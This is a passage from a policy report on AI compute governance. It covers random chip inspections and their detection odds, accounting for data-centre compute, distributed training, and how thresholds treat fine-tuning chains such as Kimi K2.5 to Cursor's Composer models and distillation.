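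The probability of at least one find falls only slightly because the expected number of finds stays the same. Forty-five draws at 5 per cent and 449 draws at 0.5 per cent both give about 2.2 expected finds. The spread around that average changes slightly, but the probability never falls below 0.894, however far the developer stretches the run. Shavit's general limit of 5 per cent on the reduction comes from trying values of b up to 20 per cent and values of k up to 100.

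The opposite tactic is to use many chips so briefly that most of them take no snapshot. Shavit proves that this cannot lower the probability of detection. The total chip time is the same, so the expected number of snapshots is the same too. Spreading them over more chips means fewer chips with two or three snapshots and more with exactly one, which is enough for detection.

With a snapshot every ten days on average, a run on 5 per cent of the chips for 30 days leaves evidence on 4.75 per cent of the stock. The same run on half the chips for three days leaves evidence on 13 per cent. Inspections that would have caught the first with a probability of 0.900 catch the second with a probability of 0.999. (The published proof leaves out a logarithm in one derivative, but the theorem is correct. The chance of a snapshot rises with time at an ever slower rate, so the chance per day is highest for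 short periods.)

Both results depend on the same conditions. The directory must list every chip the developer uses, and each chip must be equally likely to be selected. The developer must be unable to predict the snapshots, or to suppress them without leaving traces, and the hashes must survive until the inspection. Inspectors must also be able to tell that a snapshot belongs to a forbidden run, which depends on checking transcripts. Shavit had no proven method for checking them and listed this as an open problem. The second result also assumes that the inspections take place after the run has ended.

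The condition about the directory matters most here, because a chip that isn't listed can never be selected, however many rounds follow. In the example with 45 inspections, the probability of detection falls from 0.90 to 0.68 if only half of the chips in the run are in the directory, to 0.20 if a tenth are, and to zero if none are. The two theorems therefore cover splitting a run among listed chips but give no protection against moving it to unlisted ones. The scheme works across several data centres or cloud companies as long as the directory lists the chips in each.

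A developer who does only part of a training run on covered chips still risks detection. Any snapshot from the covered part contains weights that the whole run produced, so an honest transcript would reveal the run's total compute. A verifier who only added up operations would count just the covered part, which might be below the threshold.

### Several owners pooling their chips

Splitting a run among several owners can hide it even when the directory is complete. Suppose ten companies have equal stocks of chips, and each supplies a tenth of the chips for the run in the example. The run then occupies 0.5 per cent of each stock instead of 5 per cent of one. Inspectors who sample 45 chips from a single company have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Shavit considers this kind of splitting most likely under an agreement between states, because a government that wanted to break the agreement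 could order several firms to take part.

He proposes treating all owners as one and having the verifier sample from their combined stock. In the example, the run occupies 0.5 per cent of that stock, and a 90 per cent chance of detection requires about 459 inspections, or 46 per company, which is hardly more than before. The extra work comes from inspecting every owner at the same rate, including the many whose own stocks are too small for a forbidden run and whom a verifier would otherwise not inspect.

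Shavit estimated how many inspections would be needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Setting H at about 10²⁵ would require 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed is therefore not a major obstacle for runs on this scale, although he doubts that global sampling would be practical for much smaller ones. The estimate also needs regular updating, because the number of inspections rises with the chips' total computing power.

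A harder problem is giving somebody the right to inspect all of these owners. A national regulator can sample every company in its own country, but if a domestic company pools its chips with a foreign partner, the partner's share of the run is as hidden from the regulator as if it were on unregistered chips. Shavit therefore assigns the directory to an international consortium of governments.

### Accounting for the chips that are known

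In compute accounting, unlike in sampling, the operator of a data centre shows what its chips did until too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could do this with several kinds of evidence.

One kind is the partial re-run. The operator keeps a registry of its workloads that is detailed enough to repeat them. Inspectors pick short segments, run them again in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match. This confirms that the declared work took place, but it requires access to code and model weights, which a government might regard as among its most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that building the trusted data centre could take years if each side suspects the other of tampering with the hardware.

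Inspectors could check an interconnect limit without seeing any code. In large training runs, thousands of chips keep exchanging gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. A chip that answers users' questions needs fast connections to only a few dozen or a few hundred others, and the text going in and out takes very little capacity. The operator could therefore divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras to make sure nobody changes it. The pods could still serve users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run.

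Re-running the declared work lets a verifier check what a chip did, but leaves some operations unaccounted for whenever the chip did more than that work required, as with recomputation. With an interconnect limit, the verifier can establish what a chip cannot have done without reconciling every operation inside the pod.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a data centre's chip time is in limited pods and that inspectors have verified another 35 per cent by re-running samples. The operator can show that the remaining 5 per cent is too little for a forbidden run, provided that somebody tracks how it adds up over successive periods. Chips that are switched off can also count as explained. Inspectors could recognise some routine workloads by their power consumption, if they have been allowed to see the code once and record its normal pattern.

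Interconnect limits rely on training needing much more communication than serving users does, and Scher and Thiergart warn that new training methods could reduce the difference. Limits strict enough to be safe might also prevent honest operators from serving images and video. Baker and colleagues distinguish showing that known data centres are accounted for from showing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. All compute accounting begins with a list of chips and does only the first of these.

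### Small, dispersed sites and the remedies

Many rules and proposals apply only to clusters above a certain size because they assume that large training runs need large clusters. In the MIRI simulation study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that newer methods of training across small, dispersed sites weaken such rules.

This is a forecast from a simulation, and Rahman acknowledges its limits. The simulation takes its efficiency figures from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large. The largest published run of the relevant kind used about a hundredth of the compute of the larger runs that the simulation treats as feasible. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Designing a law on the assumption that the conclusion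 is wrong would be unwise, because a cluster-size rule has no backup if the conclusion is right.

Rahman rates several countermeasures, and recommends four:

| Measure | Effect against non-state actors | Effect against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
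| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has yet tested the measures against a real attempt at evasion.

A chip registry raises coverage whatever the size of the cluster. It follows each chip from the factory to its final owner, and every holder is responsible for chips that go missing. Under Shavit's proposal, owners would report sales and breakages, and losing a large number of chips would trigger an investigation. His random inspections would also test the registry, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't show it to inspectors. Dispersed training is less efficient than training in one place, so it needs more chips in total, which makes a registry that covers most chips especially hard to evade.

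Location checks would add to this. A chip answers a coded signal from several servers, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the chip's maximum distance from each server. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would be a warning. But the system depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in present chips are safe from a capable state. They expect better hardware to take at least two years. Neither location checks nor factory records help much with the old chips, and Rahman expects that gap to last as long as those chips remain useful.

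The memory limit addresses a gap in how rules define a cluster. Both the revoked US order and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measure clusters by speed alone. Rahman describes the draft treaty's threshold as the equivalent of 16 H100s. But memory also matters for training, because it determines how large a model a group of chips can hold. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Ordinary research workstations and single eight-GPU servers would remain exempt.

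This amendment would be easy to make and seems worthwhile, but the rule would still be about cluster size. Rahman says the amendment would make evasion more expensive and complicated, but not impossible. Its main benefit may be indirect, because an operation that needs more sites also needs more purchases and staff, which give investigators more chances to notice it.

Inspectors have no list of unregistered sites to sample at random, so they need a lead, such as a suspicious purchase or a tip. Rahman proposes challenge inspections, which take place at short notice wherever there is reason for suspicion. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011. Evidence from one site can lead inspectors to the others. But nobody can calculate a probability of detection for such inspections, as Shavit does for registered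 chips, so a treaty partner would have to judge how good the leads are.

Many of those leads would come from people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and work for chips of any age. Baker and colleagues suggest that measures of this kind could be the most readily available. The draft treaty would use these programmes to find hidden stockpiles and black-market sales, and would add interviews that could reveal undeclared facilities. According to its commentary, states will only sign such a treaty when fear of AI is widespread, and many people will then be willing to come forward. That is plausible for a company that hires on the open market, but a secret state project could choose staff who don't share the fear, or who have good reason to fear their own government.

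Experts disagree about this last case. Scher and Thiergart, who write mainly about agreements between states, expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective. Rahman gives whistleblower programmes a low rating for detecting violations by states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another.

A single country could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the US Senate had passed when Rahman wrote in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. It would not reward an employee who reported a forbidden training run on chips that the company had bought lawfully years before, so Rahman proposes a parallel programme for such cases.

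## Repeated fine-tuning by successive developers

Finding every chip is not enough to identify all the training that went into a model, because weights can pass between developers. One company trains a model and publishes the weights, another trains them further on its own chips, and a year later a third does the same. All three may keep perfect records and stay well below the threshold, even though the final model is the product of all three rounds of training. The model that a later run starts from is called the parent of the new model, and a party that further trains someone else's model is called a modifier.

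### Kinds of further training

In fine-tuning, the modifier trains the parent model on a fairly small set of specially prepared examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The new model keeps the parent's architecture and starts from all of its weights. Pistillo and Villalobos point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that fine-tuning uses the same basic operations as pre-training and differs only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

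Continued pre-training also starts from all of the parent model's weights, and it can add knowledge that the parent lacked because the new text is plentiful and varied.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The parent model supplies the starting weights and, in effect, the first training data, since the model learns from attempts it can already produce. Generating a token requires a forward pass (2N FLOP) and learning from it requires the usual 6N, so a token that the developer uses once requires about 8N in total.

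In model expansion, a modifier puts the parent model's weights into part of a larger network and trains the enlarged model. The formula 6ND then needs a separate calculation for each stage. If a parent with 10 billion parameters was trained on 1 trillion tokens, and a modifier doubles its size and trains it on 2 trillion more, the total is 6 × 10²² + 2.4 × 10²³, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Applying the formula once to the final size and all 3 trillion tokens overstates this total by 20 per cent, while counting only the modifier's stage understates it by 20 per cent.

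### How a percentage limit compounds

Most modifiers add very little compute, and a regulator will want to exempt them. An obvious rule exempts anyone who adds less than a set percentage of the original model's compute. The EU's guidelines use one third. How much added compute such a rule exempts depends on what "original model" means.

The table follows a chain in which every modifier adds 30 per cent, counting the first model's compute as 1:

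| Modifier | Own addition, at 30% of the parent's total | Resulting total | Total if each adds 30% of the first model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.30 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 0.51 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6th | 1.11 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 9th | 2.45 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

If "original" means the parent model, each modifier's allowance grows with the chain, and after n steps the total can reach 1.3ⁿ times the first developer's compute. The ninth modifier may add almost two and a half times as much compute as the first developer used. After nine modifications, a model that began with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could reach 1.27 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold, even though every modifier stayed within its limit.

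If "original" means the first model in the chain, the allowance stays the same and the total is 1 + 0.3n. The same model would reach only 4.4 × 10²⁵ after nine steps and need 25 modifiers to pass 10²⁶. The total grows much more slowly under this reading, but still without limit.

A ceiling requires adding up all the changes since the first model and comparing the total with the limit. The second modifier would exceed a limit of one third, because the two additions come to 60 per cent. This seems harsh on a modifier that has done no more than its predecessor and may not know what its predecessor did. The modifier would also have to trace the chain back to the first model, whereas comparing with the parent model requires only one figure from the parent's developer. That figure must still cover all the training behind the parent model, because if the developer counts only its own stage, every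 later percentage will be wrong.

### Where the 15 per cent trigger comes from

A limit of this kind is easier to defend if it marks the point where further training begins to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos tried to find that point for the revoked US order, which did not specify how to treat fine-tuning. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call "disguised model retraining". Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to follow.

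They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, and take a model's error on unfamiliar text (its test loss) to be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. They estimate the random variation in the loss at about 1 per cent, so an improvement has to be about 2 per cent before one can be 95 per cent sure that it is real. The compute needed for that is

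0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more than before. They round this up to 15 per cent and propose that fine-tuning count towards the threshold once it exceeds that share of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The words about the aggregate matter, because they stop the compounding in the table.

The 14.4 per cent figure is less reliable than its decimal place suggests. The calculation included no fine-tuned models. It uses a scaling law for models trained from scratch, where the developer increases parameters and data together, whereas a modifier usually has to keep the parent model's size. The law also includes a constant loss, 1.69 in the published fit, that more compute cannot reduce, and the exponent of 0.15 applies only to the loss above that constant. Chinchilla's fitted loss is about 1.94, so lowering its total loss by 2 per cent would take roughly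 three times the compute, not 14.4 per cent more.

Much smaller additions of compute can have large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos show that three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, did better on tests than the models they were built from, although fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute. They also mention a method called UL2R, which greatly improved some results with 0.1 to 1 per cent extra compute. So the 15 per cent threshold doesn't mark the point where new abilities begin. The better argument for it is practical. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, so a developer that uses more than 15 per cent of that compute to modify the model has spent more than $15 million and can presumably afford to file a report.

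Model expansion raises a further difficulty. Pistillo and Villalobos collect studies in which an expanded model matched one trained from scratch with 20 to 76 per cent less compute, and they suggest a lower American threshold for such models, 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest figure comes from an image model. The same method saved 39 per cent on BERT-Base and 60 per cent on a small GPT model, and another method saved 45 per cent on BERT-Base and 22.5 per cent on GPT2-Medium. These models are all tiny by current standards, and the savings may not hold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If they do, even a running total that included every operation would make the expanded model look less capable than it is.

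### The growth of reinforcement learning

The idea that further training adds little compute comes from a time when that was true. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. Developers have since put far more compute into RL, mainly to teach models to reason at length before they answer.

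A 15 per cent trigger would have covered the RL in DeepSeek's R1-Zero but not the RL in OpenAI's o1, though both models improved greatly. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1, a reasoning model, from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, partly because o1 also uses more compute on each answer. For R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, RL took about 20 per cent as much compute as the base model's pre-training and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent.

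Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. This growth must slow once RL uses most of a developer's chips, but if RL starts at 10 per cent of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI prioritised post-training, where extra compute brought better returns, and could not yet expand post-training to GPT-4.5's scale.

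RL also complicates the conversion from chip time to operations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning but only 5 to 20 per cent for RL, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently. If half of a model's chip-hours went into RL, well under half of its FLOP probably did. A percentage limit therefore has to state whether it measures chip-hours or FLOP.

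### Composer 2 and its parents

The best-documented recent chain of developers links Moonshot AI, in Beijing, to Cursor, in San Francisco. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention a parent model in its announcement, but users found that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger as calling the omission "a miss". Moonshot confirmed the connection in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor accessed the model through the cloud company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

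Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote on 20 March that only "~1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base" and that the rest came from Cursor's training, in a post reprinted by Dataconomy (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the *pretraining*, but Robinson's figure covers all the compute. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes Cursor's training as continued pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code, then a short round of fine-tuning, then RL on programming tasks.

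Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. *Composer 2.5を発表*, the Japanese edition of its product page, puts Cursor's own share of the compute at 85 per cent. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, not from Composer 2 itself, as the version number might suggest. A verifier who added Composer 2's compute to Composer 2.5's total would therefore count training that did not contribute to Composer 2.5's weights.

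Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* explains that Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then made K2.5 by training a late K2 checkpoint on about 15 trillion more. Both models use 32 billion active parameters per token, so each stage took about 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total for K2.5 is roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding Moonshot's own RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a minor source, interprets a chart from Cursor as attributing 7.5 per cent each to K2 and K2.5. That is consistent with two equal stages and suggests that Cursor counts both as "the base".

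Combined with Cursor's percentages, this gives a rough history of the whole lineage:

| Model | Compute added at this step (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Total relative to Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
| Composer 2 (from K2.5) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Composer 2.5 (also from K2.5) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

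On these figures, the parent is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and both Composers are above it. The estimate depends on Robinson having meant operations. If he meant chip-hours, and all of Cursor's work was RL on the same kind of chip, Composer 2 would be at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ using the middle of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges, or about 8 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, using the most extreme values. Cursor used newer chips for at least part of the work, which would raise these figures. Composer 2 is probably above 10²⁵, but one sentence on social media is a poor basis for deciding whether a legal duty applies. Outsiders cannot check the estimate with 6ND either, because Cursor has not disclosed its additional training data, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes for Composer 2.5.

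Compute in this chain increased eightfold in only two steps after K2, very unlike a chain of nine modifiers who each add just under a third. Cursor added three times the parent model's total compute for Composer 2 and more than five times for Composer 2.5. Any percentage limit under discussion would catch steps of that size, provided somebody reports them.

The records for Composer 2 would be scattered. Moonshot or its suppliers have the logs for its two stages, and Cursor's training job used GPUs in three regions. Fireworks AI generated the attempts for RL on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. A log from one of those clusters would look like a log from chips serving users, because generating attempts and answering questions are the same kind of work. For the same reason, the interconnect limits that Scher and Thiergart propose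 would be less effective at preventing chips from being used for RL than for pre-training.

Cursor's next model should be simpler to account for because it has no parent model to trace. The company is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the American threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that a co-founder said in June 2026 that training was under way.

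### Whether further training adds abilities or draws them out

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model could already do. If they are right, adding a modifier's operations to the total overstates how much the model has changed, and a regulator could reasonably ignore those operations. That conclusion holds only if modifiers add little compute, their training only makes existing behaviour more likely, and a regulator has no reason to be concerned about that.

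Regulators can no longer assume that developers who modify an existing model always add little compute. This is still true of nearly all the thousands of Llama variants, but not of Composer 2 or of any developer that now uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

Evidence supports the claim about existing behaviour. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of the inner workings of fine-tuned models, which found that fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms already present and rarely altered the underlying abilities. For RL, researchers compare a model's average score with its best-of-K score, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. If RL only shifts probability towards solutions the parent model could already find, the average should rise while best-of-K stays flat. Several recent papers report roughly this pattern.

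Cursor's researchers found that Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores both rose during RL, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench, a test they made from their own engineers' coding sessions. They conclude that RL did more than reweight "a fixed pool of reasoning paths". The result supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it, because best-of-K can also rise when RL makes the parent model's rare successes more common. If the parent solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success when K = 16. If RL raises the success rate to one in five, that chance becomes 97 per cent, although the parent could already find the solution. A rising best-of-K score rules out pure reweighting only when K is large enough for the parent's rare successes to appear.

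The claim is much weaker for continued pre-training, because no amount of sampling will make a model recall facts that were not in its data. Cursor also tested whether continued pre-training affects later stages. It gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each through the same fine-tuning and an identical RL run. Copies with a lower loss after fine-tuning earned higher rewards in RL. A rule that counted RL but ignored the continued pre-training before it would therefore leave out part of what produced those rewards.

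Test scores point both ways (the figures are percentages):

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | not comparable (newer version) |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer's largest gain by far is on Cursor's own test, in the software environment where it had trained. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug-fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scores less than one point above its parent, which was tested in a different set-up. Three times the parent's compute improved the score very little there, as one would expect if much of the training taught the model to use Cursor's tools. Composer 2.5 scores almost seven points above the parent, so the additional training did eventually improve more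 than familiarity with the tools. But all of these gains are in programming. Composer 2 very likely has less general ability than a model pre-trained from scratch with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the two count as equal under a simple sum of operations.

Drawing out an ability matters to anyone who uses the model. A parent model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Programmers often can, by running tests, but someone who wants a correct answer to an open scientific question usually cannot, and would find a model that succeeds one time in five much more useful. Lawmakers chose training compute as a guide to what a model will do in practice, so they have no reason to exclude abilities that became practical only through further training.

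A simple sum of training compute can still miss a large gain in capability. If o1-style training can transform a model with less than 10 per cent more compute, then a parent model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP can become far more capable and still end below 9.9 × 10²⁵. Counting every modifier's operations corrects the total, but the total barely rises when the added training is small and effective.

### Deliberate division and ordinary reuse

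A developer could use a chain of modifiers to keep each run below a threshold. For example, a first run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and two later runs of 2.5 × 10²⁵ each would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, but each run would be below a threshold of 10²⁶. Three affiliated companies might have planned this from the start, or one company might have published its weights and two unrelated developers improved them in turn. The chip records can be identical in both cases, with three owners, three periods and three amounts below the threshold.

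The difference lies in what people agreed and when, so the evidence has to come from outside the data centre. Relevant evidence would include common ownership, payments between the companies, private access to the weights, or a plan for the later stages that predates the first run. These signs can mislead, as Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 shows. Cursor had a commercial arrangement to use the model but did not mention it in its announcement, which might look like concealment in an investigation. However, the weights were public, and Moonshot congratulated Cursor within a day of the discovery. If the estimates above are roughly right, dividing the work would also have gained the two companies nothing, because Cursor's own training compute exceeded the European threshold and the combined total was far below the American one.

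Despite the phrase "disguised model retraining", the 15 per cent trigger does not distinguish honest fine-tuning from a deliberate splitting of training. It measures only how much compute a modifier added, so it can catch an honest company that added a great deal and miss a dishonest one that added 14 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos give a better reason for counting the compute, which is that models with the same capabilities should get the same treatment however their developers made them. On that reasoning, a regulator can add up the total without proving that anyone planned to split the training. It needs that proof only to punish someone for the splitting itself. Most of the chains it finds will be innocent, because open models are meant to be reused.

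## Distillation and training data generated by other models

A modifier starts from another developer's weights, but a developer can also build on an existing model without its weights, by training a new model on its outputs. This is distillation, and researchers call the old model the teacher and the new one the student. Even if the student starts from random weights, as Shavit would require, much of its ability can come from operations performed in someone else's data centre.

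### Probabilities, text and other synthetic data

In ordinary pre-training, a language model reads a text and at each point gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss depends only on the probability q that it gave to the token that really followed:

loss = −log q(actual token)

In distillation on output probabilities, the teacher reads the same text, and the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities, p:

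loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for all the others. Developers can mix the two losses, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that matching the teacher alone worked about as well as the best mixture. Developers need the teacher's probabilities, or the raw scores (logits) behind them, so the teacher is usually their own company's model or one with public weights.

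Distillation on generated text requires only the teacher model's written output. The teacher answers a large set of questions, often showing its reasoning, and the student model trains on the answers as ordinary text. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this, so it is the form of distillation that companies accuse each other of using.

Synthetic data is the wider term for training data produced by a program, and some of it involves no teacher model. For example, a short script can write millions of arithmetic problems, and in RL a model learns from its own scored attempts. Other cases are harder to classify because an older model influences what the new one learns, but the new one doesn't imitate the older one's answers. Epoch AI mentions that Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also train reward models to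 score attempts in RL.

### Why a student needs less compute of its own

Suppose that at some point in a text the next word is "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent. A student model trained on real text gets one outcome per example, so it would need about 84 examples to estimate the 30 per cent with a standard error of 5 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 84) = 0.05). A good teacher model supplies the estimate with the first example. The actual reduction in examples is far less than 84-fold, because models also learn from similar passages and the teacher's own estimate is imperfect.

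The probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers also help the student. If the right word is "dog" and the teacher gives "wolf" a much higher probability than "lorry", the student learns something about meaning that the sentence alone doesn't contain. Busbridge and colleagues list this as one of several proposed explanations for why distillation works. Another is that the teacher filters out noise. They report that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

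A student model trained on generated text can skip the search for an answer. Suppose a model with N parameters solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Finding one solution by trial and error takes about 1,000 × 2N operations per token of the solution. Training on that solution takes 6N operations per token, over 300 times fewer. Few developers would train on problems this hard, but the same principle applies to easier ones. The search still requires compute, but someone other than the student's developer can supply it.

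The student can also be smaller than the teacher, so it needs less compute to process each token. Companies usually distill models to reduce the cost of running them after release.

### One student under three counts

Consider a student with 70 billion parameters that trains on 10¹² tokens. The teacher has 405 billion parameters and took as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B. Busbridge and colleagues split the cost of distillation into three parts, which in this report's approximation are:

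C ≈ 6 × NS × DS + 2 × NT × DS + 6 × NT × DT

NS and NT are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, DS is the number of tokens the student learns from, and DT is the number the teacher was trained on. The middle term is the compute for the teacher's forward pass on each token the student learns from, which is about the same whether the teacher generates the token or only assigns probabilities to it.

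| What the rule counts | Operations added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Also generating the tokens | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Also training the teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

Only the third count exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, and none exceeds the American one. The third count is 93 times the first, although all three are for the same weights.

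Generating the data in this example takes almost twice as much compute as training the student. Generation takes more compute than training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, because 2NT is then greater than 6NS. The second count also depends on how much of the generated data the developer discards. Developers often have a teacher write several answers and keep only the ones that pass a test. If the developer in this example kept one token in twelve, generation would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second count would reach 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

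Generating training data can account for a large or trivial share of total compute. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on text written by GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, which it calls a relatively extreme case.

The operations in the three rows may also appear in three different sets of records. The student's maker has the log of the student's training. If the teacher runs in another company's data centre, the log there is a record of serving a customer. The teacher's own training, recorded in a third log, may have ended years earlier. A developer could own all three logs and still report only the student's training. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that its developer never markets and uses only to produce a smaller model for sale.

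The teacher's compute total can still be growing while the student trains. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI notes that one of them, Maverick, was technically "codistilled", meaning that it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. The third count would then have to stop at the last Behemoth checkpoint that supplied data to Maverick, because Behemoth's later training could not have affected Maverick.

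### When distillation beats ordinary training

The importance of counting the teacher's compute depends on how much compute distillation saves. Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students learning from the teachers' output probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 per cent. Earlier evidence had been mixed. Distillation had improved models in Google's Gemma family, for instance, but another group had found that it made models worse.

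When the teacher's compute was not counted, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training with the same compute budget. Ordinary training always caught up once the budget was large enough, and that budget was higher for larger students.

Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute budget included the teacher's training, distillation did worse than direct training at every budget. A developer that wants one model of a given size and has no teacher is better off training that model directly. Distillation can be worthwhile if the teacher already exists, will itself be deployed to customers, or will be used to train several students.

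When a new teacher is trained for a single student, distillation moves most of the compute outside the student's training run without reducing the total needed for a given ability. A threshold that counts only the student's run will therefore register less compute for that ability than one that also counts the teacher's.

That seems to favour including the teacher's training, but two other findings make the teacher's compute a poor measure of what the student gained. First, the teacher's size and data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss would therefore produce equally good students even if one had wasted half its training compute, yet the third count would differ greatly between those students. Second, Busbridge and colleagues confirmed the "capacity gap", in which a student learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately strong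 one because it can't imitate the stronger one well. A developer that switched to a teacher trained with ten times the compute could therefore raise the student's total tenfold and end up with a worse student.

The split between the three terms also varies much more than the worked example suggests. For a student with over 10 billion parameters and total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, the best split under the fitted formula is about equal between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. With a total of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the three cumulative counts would be 8 × 10²⁴, 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵, and the second and third would exceed the European threshold. This extrapolates far beyond the study, in which training the largest model on the most data would have taken only 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, about 250 times less than 10²⁵.

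The study also provides little evidence about distillation on generated text, because it measured how well students predicted ordinary web pages, not whether they could solve problems. A teacher that has found new solutions through RL can pass on something that more web text might never supply, so ordinary training might not catch up with distillation in the same way.

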